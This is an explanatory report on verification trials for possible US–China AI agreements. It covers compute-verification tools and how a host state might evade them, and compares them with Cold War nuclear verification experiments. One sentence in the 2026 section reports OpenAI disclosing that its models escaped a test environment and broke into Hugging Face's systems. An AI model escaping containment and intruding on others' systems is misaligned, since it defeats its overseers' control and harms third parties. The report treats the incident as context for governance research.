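# Trial inspections and joint verification exercises for AI agreements

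## What a verification trial is and what an AI trial would test

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. A verification trial is a rehearsal of all or part of that work, and its result does not determine whether anyone has complied with a treaty. Governments have run such trials for nuclear and chemical weapons since the 1960s. Trials for artificial intelligence are very new and concern agreements that do not yet exist, such as a deal between the United States and China to limit how fast either side builds more capable systems.

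Any check of this sort has a host, whose site, weapon, model or computers are inspected, and an inspector, who checks the host's claims. Technical papers mostly call them the prover and the verifier. The inspector has to become confident that a claim is true, while the host has to protect secrets unrelated to the claim, such as a warhead's design in arms control or a model's weights and customer data in AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because the openness that would demonstrate a state's compliance may also make that state less secure.

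Neither party knows beforehand whether the procedure works. It may produce a miss (a violation goes undetected) or a false alarm (the inspector accuses a party that complied), and it can be hard to tell from the data alone which has occurred. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a mismatch in a computer's records could come from cheating, a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. Hosts who can always blame a malfunction won't be deterred, and the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every bug as a breach. Cankaya therefore wants tests that catalog common false alarms and their causes before anyone relies on the system.

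Arms controllers have two standard ways of easing the conflict over secrets. The first is managed access, in which the parties negotiate limits on what inspectors see and do, so that inspectors can check a claim without learning unrelated secrets. The second is an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. CIVET, a nuclear system that Cankaya cites as a precedent, analyzes detector readings from a warhead and releases only a go or no-go result. But both sides have to trust the equipment. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

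### Five kinds of trial

Trials differ mainly in how much of the situation is real. The table gives the typical case for each kind, but actual exercises often mix kinds.

| Kind of trial | Site | Equipment | Adversary | Secrets | Rival governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component attack test | Laboratory or test rack | Real | Real attackers, hired for the purpose | Usually stand-ins | Absent |
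| Mock inspection | Real or realistic | Partly real | Role-players | Sometimes real | Usually absent |
| Joint experiment | Real | Real | A real rival, on its best behavior | Real | Present |
| Remote-monitoring rehearsal | Real, observed from outside | Real | Often none | Real, and still inside the building | Not needed |
| Tabletop simulation | Imagined | Imagined | Role-players | Invented | Played by participants |

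In a component attack test, a red team tries to defeat a single device or piece of software to expose its weaknesses. This is the most direct way to learn about misses, but it can make the device look more secure than it is. Cankaya notes that a state could practice its attacks in secret on a replica and use only those that had proved reliable, so a red team with two weeks and one copy of the equipment is a weaker opponent than such a state.

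In a mock inspection, some participants play inspectors and others play hosts, and they carry out a site visit under draft rules, as British and Norwegian teams did with a dummy warhead in the UK–Norway Initiative. The exercise may rehearse a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection that a party requests because it suspects a violation. For AI, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centers as deployable now because there is no technical obstacle to them. It also cites a four-level auditing scheme whose top level, which combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of hardware samples, is not yet feasible. "Deployable" here means that inspectors could enter a data center. A mock inspection would test whether they could learn anything there without exposing the host's secrets.

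Joint experiments are rarer, because rival governments have to bring instruments to each other's sensitive sites. The model is the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test grounds. The governments in such an experiment really do distrust each other, though nobody is trying to cheat.

In a remote-monitoring rehearsal, analysts try to find or describe a site from afar, so they need no host's permission. They use public sources or national technical means, which are a state's own systems, such as satellites, for monitoring another state without entering its territory. Treaties have long protected this kind of monitoring. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each party undertook not to interfere with the other's national technical means, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of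 Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, borrows that treaty's wording.

A tabletop simulation uses no real sites or equipment. Players receive a scenario, such as an unexplained anomaly at a data center, and must decide whom to accuse and how far to escalate. Engineers tend not to address these decisions. Cankaya, for example, calls the meaning of an "investigation" partly political and sets it aside.

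### Three claims an inspector might have to check

A trial needs a claim to test, and the same few claims recur in proposals for AI agreements. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists two that concern machines the inspector already knows about.

*These computers ran only inference.* A workload, the computing job a machine is running, is broadly either training a model or inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests. An agreement that slowed the building of new models while leaving existing services alone would depend on this claim. It is hard to prove because the host must account for everything the machines did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers the related claim that no large training run took place, and warns that a cheat could divide a run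 among many modest sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. Training and inference also overlap, since some training methods have a model generate large volumes of text and learn from the results, and that generation is itself inference.

*The model in use is the one that was tested.* Government bodies such as the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models, but a good result means little if the developer then runs a different model. Verification can establish that the code and weights evaluated match those deployed without establishing that the evaluation measures anything useful, and Scher and Thiergart treat these as separate problems.

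*No large undeclared cluster exists.* Undeclared sites are those a party has not reported under an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates verification of declared sites from the search for undeclared ones, because perfect knowledge of the declared machines is worth little if a rival is training elsewhere. An inspector searching for undeclared sites has no host to question and no building to enter. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret buildings. Baker and colleagues also suggest using whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a less robust supplement.

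### Four technical tools

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software or model it has loaded. The chip computes a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the data, and signs it with a private key stored inside the chip. The inspector compares that hash with the hash of the model that evaluators tested, so attestation applies most directly to the tested-model claim. It doesn't verify that the hardware itself can be trusted. Anyone who extracts the key can forge statements, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Cankaya thinks the field should largely give up on chips that two rivals both trust, citing an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering its chemical doping. The change added no circuitry and was almost undetectable under an electron microscope. Harack and colleagues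 see more promise in the security features of current AI chips, but they also want research on how well those features withstand very sophisticated attacks.

A network tap copies or records data passing through a cable. In Cankaya's design, the tap sends the inspector only hashes of the traffic, and the host keeps the traffic itself. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the host must feed the matching data into isolated computers on its own premises, which return a verdict and little else. The host cannot secretly alter its records, because the altered data would no longer match the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the tap on the link between a data center and the outside world to cover a whole cluster at once. A tap there records prompts and answers but misses traffic among the chips inside, which is most of the traffic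 in a training run, and anything that leaves by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines.

Measuring power is less intrusive but also reveals less. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used a language model to distinguish training from inference based on readings of power, memory, temperature and similar signals. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a state is disguising its work, unless the host briefly opens its code so that the inspector can collect correctly labeled examples. Baker and colleagues instead use power readings to estimate how much computing a site did, then compare that estimate with the total for its declared jobs. Power readings cannot show which model ran or for what purpose. And if the declared jobs ran more efficiently than the inspector assumed, the host could use the spare computing for undeclared work without its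 power use looking unusual.

Recomputation means re-running a random sample of recorded work on trusted machines to check that the record is true. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector re-runs *n* of them, the probability of hitting at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

According to this formula, which Cankaya uses, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching a host that falsified 1% of its records, and 3,000 checks give the same chance at 0.1%. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data center, so sampling remains practical even at very large sites. The formula assumes that each check is infallible and that the record is complete, since sampling cannot detect work that the host never recorded.

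An honest re-run of an AI computation can differ slightly from the original, because AI chips round off as they add and the rounding depends on the order of addition. Cankaya would have the host log the details that fix the order, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. An emulator built on this idea has worked on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, though only as a proof of concept. The re-runs also need computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cankaya instead proposes using three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, and releasing a verdict only if all three results match.

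The case for an inference-only claim would probably combine these tools. The tap provides a fixed record, recomputation checks that the record is true, and power readings help show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this last step compute accounting. All these checks fail if someone has run a cable around the tap, so Cankaya makes guards, cameras and wiring inspections a precondition. A red team testing the tap on a laboratory bench would not find such a cable.

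### Why trials became a live question in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 a day later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. They worry that AI systems will take over designing their successors, and that progress will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

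In early June, before the letter, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that experts explained the appeal to government by saying that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want a neutral arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

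The letter does not mention verification or trials. Within weeks, Amodo connected it to verification, arguing that verification tools would let the United States and China pace development without naively trusting each other. Few of those tools had been tried outside a laboratory. A year earlier, Baker and colleagues had written that many had not been built or seriously stress-tested, and that people could probably circumvent the chip-based and device-based ones until research advanced. Harack and colleagues were more optimistic and thought that, with serious effort, verifying compliance with rules for data centers could become possible within a few years.

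Some of the parts are already in commercial use. Cankaya mentions 60 devices that the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed in Frankfurt to tap and timestamp its network traffic. But those devices serve financial regulation, and a stock exchange is a much more cooperative host than a rival state. On AI servers, Amodo was still building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation, while the startup Lucid Computing had opened a rack of machines to a government-funded red team.

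Export controls offer a way to start without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests, among other methods, having an auditor direct a live video walkthrough of a foreign data center to confirm that restricted chips are where they should be. It argues that checks developed for this purpose could later support an international AI agreement. But a chip buyer has a commercial reason to cooperate, which a rival government might not have.

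## The 1988 US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment

The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of two underground nuclear explosions that both sides measured, one in Nevada in August 1988 and one near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. It is the obvious precedent for a joint US–China experiment on AI, but an imperfect one, because AI researchers do not yet have a specific limit to check. The American and Soviet scientists did, because their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions 14 years earlier and both said they were obeying it.

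### A treaty that nobody had ratified

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974. It bars both countries from underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The 150-kiloton limit is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

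The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Henry Kissinger raised the figure overnight because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. Both authors had a stake in the dispute that followed. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that favored a complete test ban.

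The two governments began observing the limit in 1976 without ratifying the treaty. President Carter set the treaty aside to pursue a complete ban, and the Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests, with geological data, for every distinct testing area. This data could have addressed the senators' doubts, but it was due only upon ratification, so the Senate had to decide without it.

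Even that exchange might not have satisfied the doubters. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the treaty gave the United States no independent way to check the yields the Soviet Union declared. A jointly measured explosion would provide such a check.

### Estimating yield from a distance

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth and usually reach a distant seismometer first. An analyst measures the largest swing in the first few seconds, adjusts it for the wave's period and the distance traveled, and takes a logarithm to get a magnitude. After averaging over many stations, the analyst converts the magnitude *m* into a yield *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield:

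*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*Y*)

The US government kept its values of *a* and *b* secret. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, published values of 4.48 for *a* and 0.79 for *b* for explosions at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site used for the site's largest tests. With those constants, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.2.

American analysts had derived their formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Nevada lies on hot, geologically young rock that absorbs much of the seismic energy, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan is old and cold and transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a P-wave magnitude 0.3 to 0.4 units higher in Kazakhstan. Because the scale is logarithmic, an uncorrected offset of Δ*m* multiplies the inferred yield by 10^(Δ*m*/*b*). The table applies this to a 150-kiloton test, using Sykes's slope and a common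 round value of 0.75.

| Offset left uncorrected | Inferred yield if *b* = 0.75 | Inferred yield if *b* = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 257 kt | 250 kt |
| 0.30 | 377 kt | 360 kt |
| 0.35 | 439 kt | 416 kt |
| 0.40 | 512 kt | 481 kt |

An error of 0.35 units, the correction Sykes and his colleagues used, makes a lawful test look almost three times its actual size. The United States had seen this effect with LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton device it exploded on an Alaskan island in 1965. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

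In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring center agreed unanimously that estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction made missed violations less likely but false alarms more likely. If the true offset was 0.35, half of it would remain, and a test at the legal limit would appear to be about 250 kilotons (first row of the table). Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for the US government's repeated charges, between 1981 and 1990, that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the treaty.

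Outside the government, Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, while those who suspected cheating put them at 260 to 800 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. Analysts who applied the same method to American tests got estimates above the limit for about as many. Some estimates above the limit are expected when both countries test close to it and every measurement has some random error.

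Random error was a second source of argument. Officials described American estimates as accurate to a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. That was within the range but misleading about the opportunity to cheat, because a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1-in-40 chance of registering at 150 or less, and an equal chance of registering above 600. A country that cheated could not control the direction of the error, and each further illegal test would raise the chance that at least one looked like a flagrant violation.

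Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining estimates from different kinds of waves. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K*^(1/√*Z*), so three methods with a factor of two have a combined factor of about 1.5. Averaging does not remove the geological bias. To remove it, the United States needed Soviet explosions whose yields it knew by other means.

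### CORRTEX

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the shock wave at the test site instead. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, the administration reasoned that remote seismology could not estimate yields accurately enough to verify compliance. It proposed using an on-site method called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments) for every test above 50 kilotons.

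Weeks before the explosion, workers start drilling a second hole, called a satellite hole, about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb. They lower an electrical cable to a point deeper than the bomb and connect it to a recorder at the surface. When the bomb explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it at the point the wave has reached. The recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return, which gives the length that is still intact. This length shrinks as the shock wave spreads, and simple geometry converts it into the shock wave's radius at each moment. A more powerful bomb drives the shock wave outward faster.

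The yield comes from fitting a formula to those readings. One version of the Los Alamos Formula, an empirical rule based on past American tests, gives the radius *R* in meters after *t* milliseconds:

*R* = 6.29 × *Y*^(1/3) × (*t* / *Y*^(1/3))^0.475

For a 150-kiloton explosion, analysts use readings from about 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, as the shock wave's radius grows from 11 to 24 meters. In the types of rock where the United States had experience, the radius during this interval depends little on the rock and rather weakly on the yield. The formula puts the shock wave at 15.1 meters after one millisecond for a 150-kiloton explosion and at 15.9 meters for a 200-kiloton one. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an error of one meter in locating the crushing point would shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Inspectors therefore have to survey a hole hundreds of meters deep with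 great care.

The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. Van der Vink and Paine note that the claim rested on four experiments with satellite holes in Nevada, and that officials often left out the condition about familiar rock in public. The estimate can be far off when the formula fits the rock poorly. For one low-yield explosion in alluvium, a loose sediment, the Los Alamos Formula gave only about 60% of the true yield.

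CORRTEX also required the host to reveal more than seismology did. The Office of Technology Assessment listed three exposures:

- Foreign personnel would spend perhaps ten weeks at the site before each test and could watch the preparations.
- They would have to examine the outside of the canister holding the bomb, because an oddly shaped or oversized canister could distort the shock wave.
- The cable would tend to pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, and a detailed analysis of the pulse could reveal how the weapon was designed and how well it worked.

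American engineers designed their recorder not to capture the sensitive part of the pulse, and the study suggested insisting that any Soviet recorder in Nevada work the same way. The United States also made detailed plans for hosting Soviet visitors and judged the security risk acceptable. Radiochemical analysis of the explosion's residue would have been more accurate, with an error of about 10%, but it could require information about the weapon's design.

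Critics thought this was a lot of intrusion for little gain. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could also reach a factor of 1.3 once analysts had calibrated the Soviet site by matching its seismic signals to explosions of known yield. Seismic stations would also help detect secret tests, which CORRTEX could not do because it needs a hole drilled beside the bomb in advance. The office therefore suggested using CORRTEX on a few explosions to calibrate the seismometers and then relying on seismology. Administration witnesses called its study flawed at a congressional hearing in June 1988, but provided no technical evidence when the committee asked for it.

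Some officials may have liked CORRTEX because of its limits. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in September 1988 that some people in government hoped time spent on CORRTEX would hold off pressure for a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons scientists had a similar motive.

### The private monitoring project of 1986

While the governments argued about data from Soviet territory, NRDC, a private group, collected some. On May 28, 1986, it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three American seismic stations near the Semipalatinsk test site. In *Советско-американский проект*, Amramina and Pilipenko describe a parallel agreement for Soviet stations in the United States. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that the first American station was in place by July 9. The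 station's scientists came from three American universities.

Both sides were open about the project's political purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the authorities had approved it to convince skeptics that monitoring devices inside the Soviet Union could verify a test ban. The Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from August 1985 to February 1987, so at first the stations had no nearby nuclear explosions to record.

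The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size. One released the energy of ten tons of TNT, and an instrument 255 kilometers away recorded it clearly. This was useful evidence of how well seismic waves, particularly high-frequency ones, travel through Kazakhstan. But an explosion at the treaty limit would be 15,000 times larger, so the experiment could not by itself determine how large the biggest Soviet tests had been. It did show that the Soviet government would let American instruments operate near its main test site.

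The White House made little use of this opening. In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The administration rejected the idea while still complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. An earlier plan for a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk had also failed. American negotiators proposed the station in 1979, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then it had invaded Afghanistan, and new US restrictions on technology exports blocked delivery of the equipment. The private track nonetheless continued, and in April 1988 the Geological Survey and a consortium of American universities set up a joint seismic program with the Soviet Academy.

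### The two explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment at their Washington summit in December 1987. President Reagan said in a statement that the aim was to help reach agreement on verification measures for the 1974 treaty and its companion treaty on peaceful explosions (Reagan Library, 1988). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, an archive of photographs and recollections, describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories had met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. Foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988. It provided for one explosion in each country, with both sides measuring the yield of each on site.

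The visits began months before the explosions. Staff raised a Soviet flag at the Nevada Test Site in January 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reports that in June, 34 American technicians were working at the Soviet site, and six of the Soviet scientists in Nevada had already been there for three earlier tests that year. The Soviet team had its own equipment trailer in Nevada. A photograph from August shows specialists from both countries standing beside the test container at Semipalatinsk before crews lowered it into the ground.

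The Nevada explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place on August 17. The Americans had put one CORRTEX cable in the hole with the bomb and another in a satellite hole. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

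The chief American negotiator said the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. He was probably right, and CORRTEX probably worked as promised. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the two readings were 11% and 16% too high, well within the claimed margin of 30%. But an inspector who treated every reading above the 150-kiloton limit as a violation would have accused a country that had complied. An agreement therefore needs both an instrument and a rule for judging readings near the limit. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, for example, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would read above 195 only about once in 40 tries.

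The Soviet explosion followed on September 14. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two types of seismic waves to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, comfortably within the limit. They used calibration curves derived before the test, so they had not fitted their formula to its result.

On the day of that explosion, Reagan declared that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and that the Soviet Union should accept its routine use, according to the Reagan Library. Two explosions were weak evidence for this, and both hosts knew well in advance which tests the visitors would measure and prepared for them together. The experiment also gave critics a new argument, because the seismometers that the administration had called unreliable had apparently come closer than CORRTEX to the planned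 yield in Nevada.

Outsiders could not settle the matter, because the US government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet test or those of five earlier Soviet tests that Moscow had disclosed. Soviet officials said they did not object to publication. Campaigners sued for the data, but the court dismissed their case after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1989, however, a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. Seismologists also had measurements of four of them from a station in Norway, and all four agreed to within a factor of 1.3. That supported the critics, though with only four data points. Broader comparisons had to wait until test-site records were published, which *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights for today's nuclear monitoring* reported in 2008.

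### The 1990 protocols

The George H.W. Bush administration concluded new verification protocols for both treaties, and the Senate unanimously consented to ratification on September 25, 1990. The protocols gave something to each camp, including the on-site measurement that the Reagan administration had wanted. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), they also provided for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, along with data exchanges and national technical means. The Center dates ratification to December 11, 1990, and credits it to the success of the joint experiments.

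Much of the evidence that the Soviet Union was complying with the 150-kiloton limit predated the experiment. The Air Force's advisers had conceded in 1977 that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction, and in February 1987 a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory told the Senate that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The disagreement inside Washington was largely about whether to restrict testing any further. Van der Vink and Paine, who make this argument most forcefully, add that the agencies judging whether the treaty could be verified themselves opposed further restrictions.

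The experiment still gave American scientists something that existing seismic records could not, a Soviet explosion they had measured themselves. They could use it to calibrate their estimates of old tests as well as new ones. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped claiming "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The new data may have contributed to this retreat, but relations with Moscow were also improving rapidly, and the timing alone does not show how much each contributed.

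The participants valued the contact more than the data. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, rather than any monitoring procedure. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, recalled the two sides building trust step by step. These are friendly recollections from people who went on to work together, so they are weak evidence about the treaty. They fit the James Martin Center's account, which describes the experiment as a product of the thaw that began after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The thaw allowed the laboratories to host each other, and the visits gave both governments practical experience of on-site measurement to draw on in the protocols.

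In *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, David Hafemeister concluded from the ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and two other arms treaties that presenting technical issues early makes them much less political in the final debate. The joint measurements came 14 years after the threshold treaty was signed, when each method already had a political camp behind it. They also came too late to be of much use against Soviet violations. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on October 24, 1990, seven weeks before ratification, so inspectors never used the new protocols to measure a Soviet explosion.

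## Warhead dismantlement trials: the 1967 US field test and the UK–Norway Initiative

The inspectors in Nevada and Kazakhstan could measure the size of an explosion, which was what they needed to know, without looking inside the bomb. Confirming that a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead is harder because the warhead's design is secret. The measurements that would best show that a warhead is real, such as those of its shape and the type and quantity of its materials, would also help another state design one.

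In 1967 the United States mixed fake weapons with real ones, then counted how many fakes its inspectors caught and how many secrets they were exposed to. From 2007 Britain and Norway practiced following a mock warhead through a mock weapons plant, and built an information barrier to check the warhead. The American test produced much better figures on how often a host can fool inspectors, while the British and Norwegian exercises gave a fuller picture of how an inspection would run from day to day.

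### Field Test FT-34

In September 1965 the American ambassador to the United Nations, Arthur Goldberg, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each destroy a substantial number of nuclear weapons and let the other verify it. The United States would transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000, and both would get the uranium by dismantling weapons. Before carrying out such a proposal, the US government needed to know what a Soviet inspector might learn at an American weapons plant.

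Project CLOUD GAP ran the field test. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up the project in 1963 to test whether arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the plants, and its November 1967 memo, *Project Cloud Gap*, recorded its staff's view that the test would be "of doubtful value".

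The test ran from June to October 1967 at four plants that routinely retired old weapons. According to the final report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the test used 40 real weapons, all due for retirement, and 32 fakes, in four identical batches. The 26 inspectors, nearly all serving military officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, mostly worked in teams of two or four. They examined the weapons at the Pantex plant in Texas but could not watch the disassembly. Afterwards they followed the pieces to Colorado (plutonium), Tennessee (uranium) and Kentucky (cases and other non-nuclear parts).

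Every fake contained some uranium or plutonium, and the designers meant each of the four types to fail at a different point:

- A practice bomb should have given itself away to a Geiger counter or a look through its access door.
- An imitation artillery shell needed a gamma spectrometer, which identifies radioactive materials from the energies of their gamma rays.
- A modified training bomb should have failed only under X-ray.
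- A dummy warhead from the Hawk, an Army missile, should have passed every check.

Teams worked at four levels of access, each adding to the one before. They had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

| Access to the weapons | Real weapons accepted | Fakes caught | All calls correct | Classified items exposed in the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior only: size, weight, visible features | 85% | 3% | 48% | 34 |
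| Plus open access doors and Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 68% | 41 |
| Plus photographs, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 92% | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| Plus X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 80% | 112 |

Teams that saw only the exteriors (top row) scored 48%. Calling every weapon real would have scored 56%, since 40 of the 72 were. These teams caught almost no fakes and wrongly accused the host of faking 15% of the real weapons, so about six in seven of their accusations were false alarms. The agency concluded that some inspectors had been guessing.

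Teams with X-rays made far more reliable accusations, about nine in ten of which were correct. But they still missed 38% of the fakes, and roughly a quarter of the weapons they accepted were fake. The designers had expected X-ray teams to catch 75% of the fakes. Heavy shielding hid parts of some weapons, and the plates were confusing where many components overlapped.

Better-qualified inspectors might have done better, so the agency ran a second exercise in which five three-person teams from the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories judged the same types of weapon from written information. With the X-ray information they caught 58% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the officers had. They got everything right only when given the information an inspector would get from watching and measuring the whole disassembly. Even then, some were only 99% sure that the real weapons would explode with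 full force. The comparison is rough because these teams could not handle the weapons, but it suggests that access mattered more than expertise.

### The cost in secrets

Classification specialists attended every inspection and listed the classified items it exposed. Most of the increase at the highest access level came from the X-ray plates, which raised the number of classified items exposed during the weapon inspections from 6 to 58. The totals in the table include some duplicates because inspectors could learn the same fact at more than one plant.

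A count also gives trivial and grave secrets the same weight. The agency therefore asked experts to score what a foreign state would gain at each level of access. The average scores were 8.6, 18.1, 27.4 and 97.2 for the four levels in the table, and 445.2 for full access to the disassembly. A few very high scores raised the last average, but the order of the levels is clear enough. Full access was the only level at which inspectors identified every weapon correctly, and it was by far the most damaging to the host.

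Some secrets leaked through things a host might not think to guard. Inspectors could work out one weapon's radar frequency by measuring its external antenna. Empty shipping containers, which were not classified on their own, revealed the dimensions of the nuclear cores they were built to carry. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample from a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information.

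The plants deliberately hid nothing, because the agency wanted to see how much would leak. It estimated that a purpose-built plant, with standard tools, masked weapons and blended uranium, could cut the number of items exposed at the lowest access level from 34 to 1. The same plant would still expose 59 items at the X-ray level, because no building can stop X-rays from showing what is inside a weapon. A host could therefore protect almost everything only by limiting inspectors to the lowest access level, where they had done worse than chance.

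The inspectors recorded only 56% of the classified items exposed to them. This is little reassurance to a host, because Soviet specialists would presumably have known better what to look for.

### Cheating in the laboratory

The inspectors also had to confirm that the recovered uranium and plutonium were what the host claimed. They did this in the host's laboratories, where the host's staff cheated on 187 of 504 sample operations. In one trick, the staff remotely adjusted a mass spectrometer, which measures the mix of isotopes in a sample, so that the uranium seemed about 2% richer in uranium-235.

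Inspectors detected 7 of the 187 deceptions, or about 4%. Most of these detections were due to luck. For example, rigged equipment malfunctioned, and one technician remarked in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of the spectrometer the night before. Three professional scientists from the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant went last and detected none of the 12 deceptions they faced.

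The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still called a 4% chance of getting caught a substantial risk for a cheat. If that risk were the same and independent for every attempt, a host would have about an even chance of getting caught at least once in 18 attempts. But the staff corrected their mistakes along the way, so later attempts were less likely to be caught than earlier ones. The agency firmly recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory.

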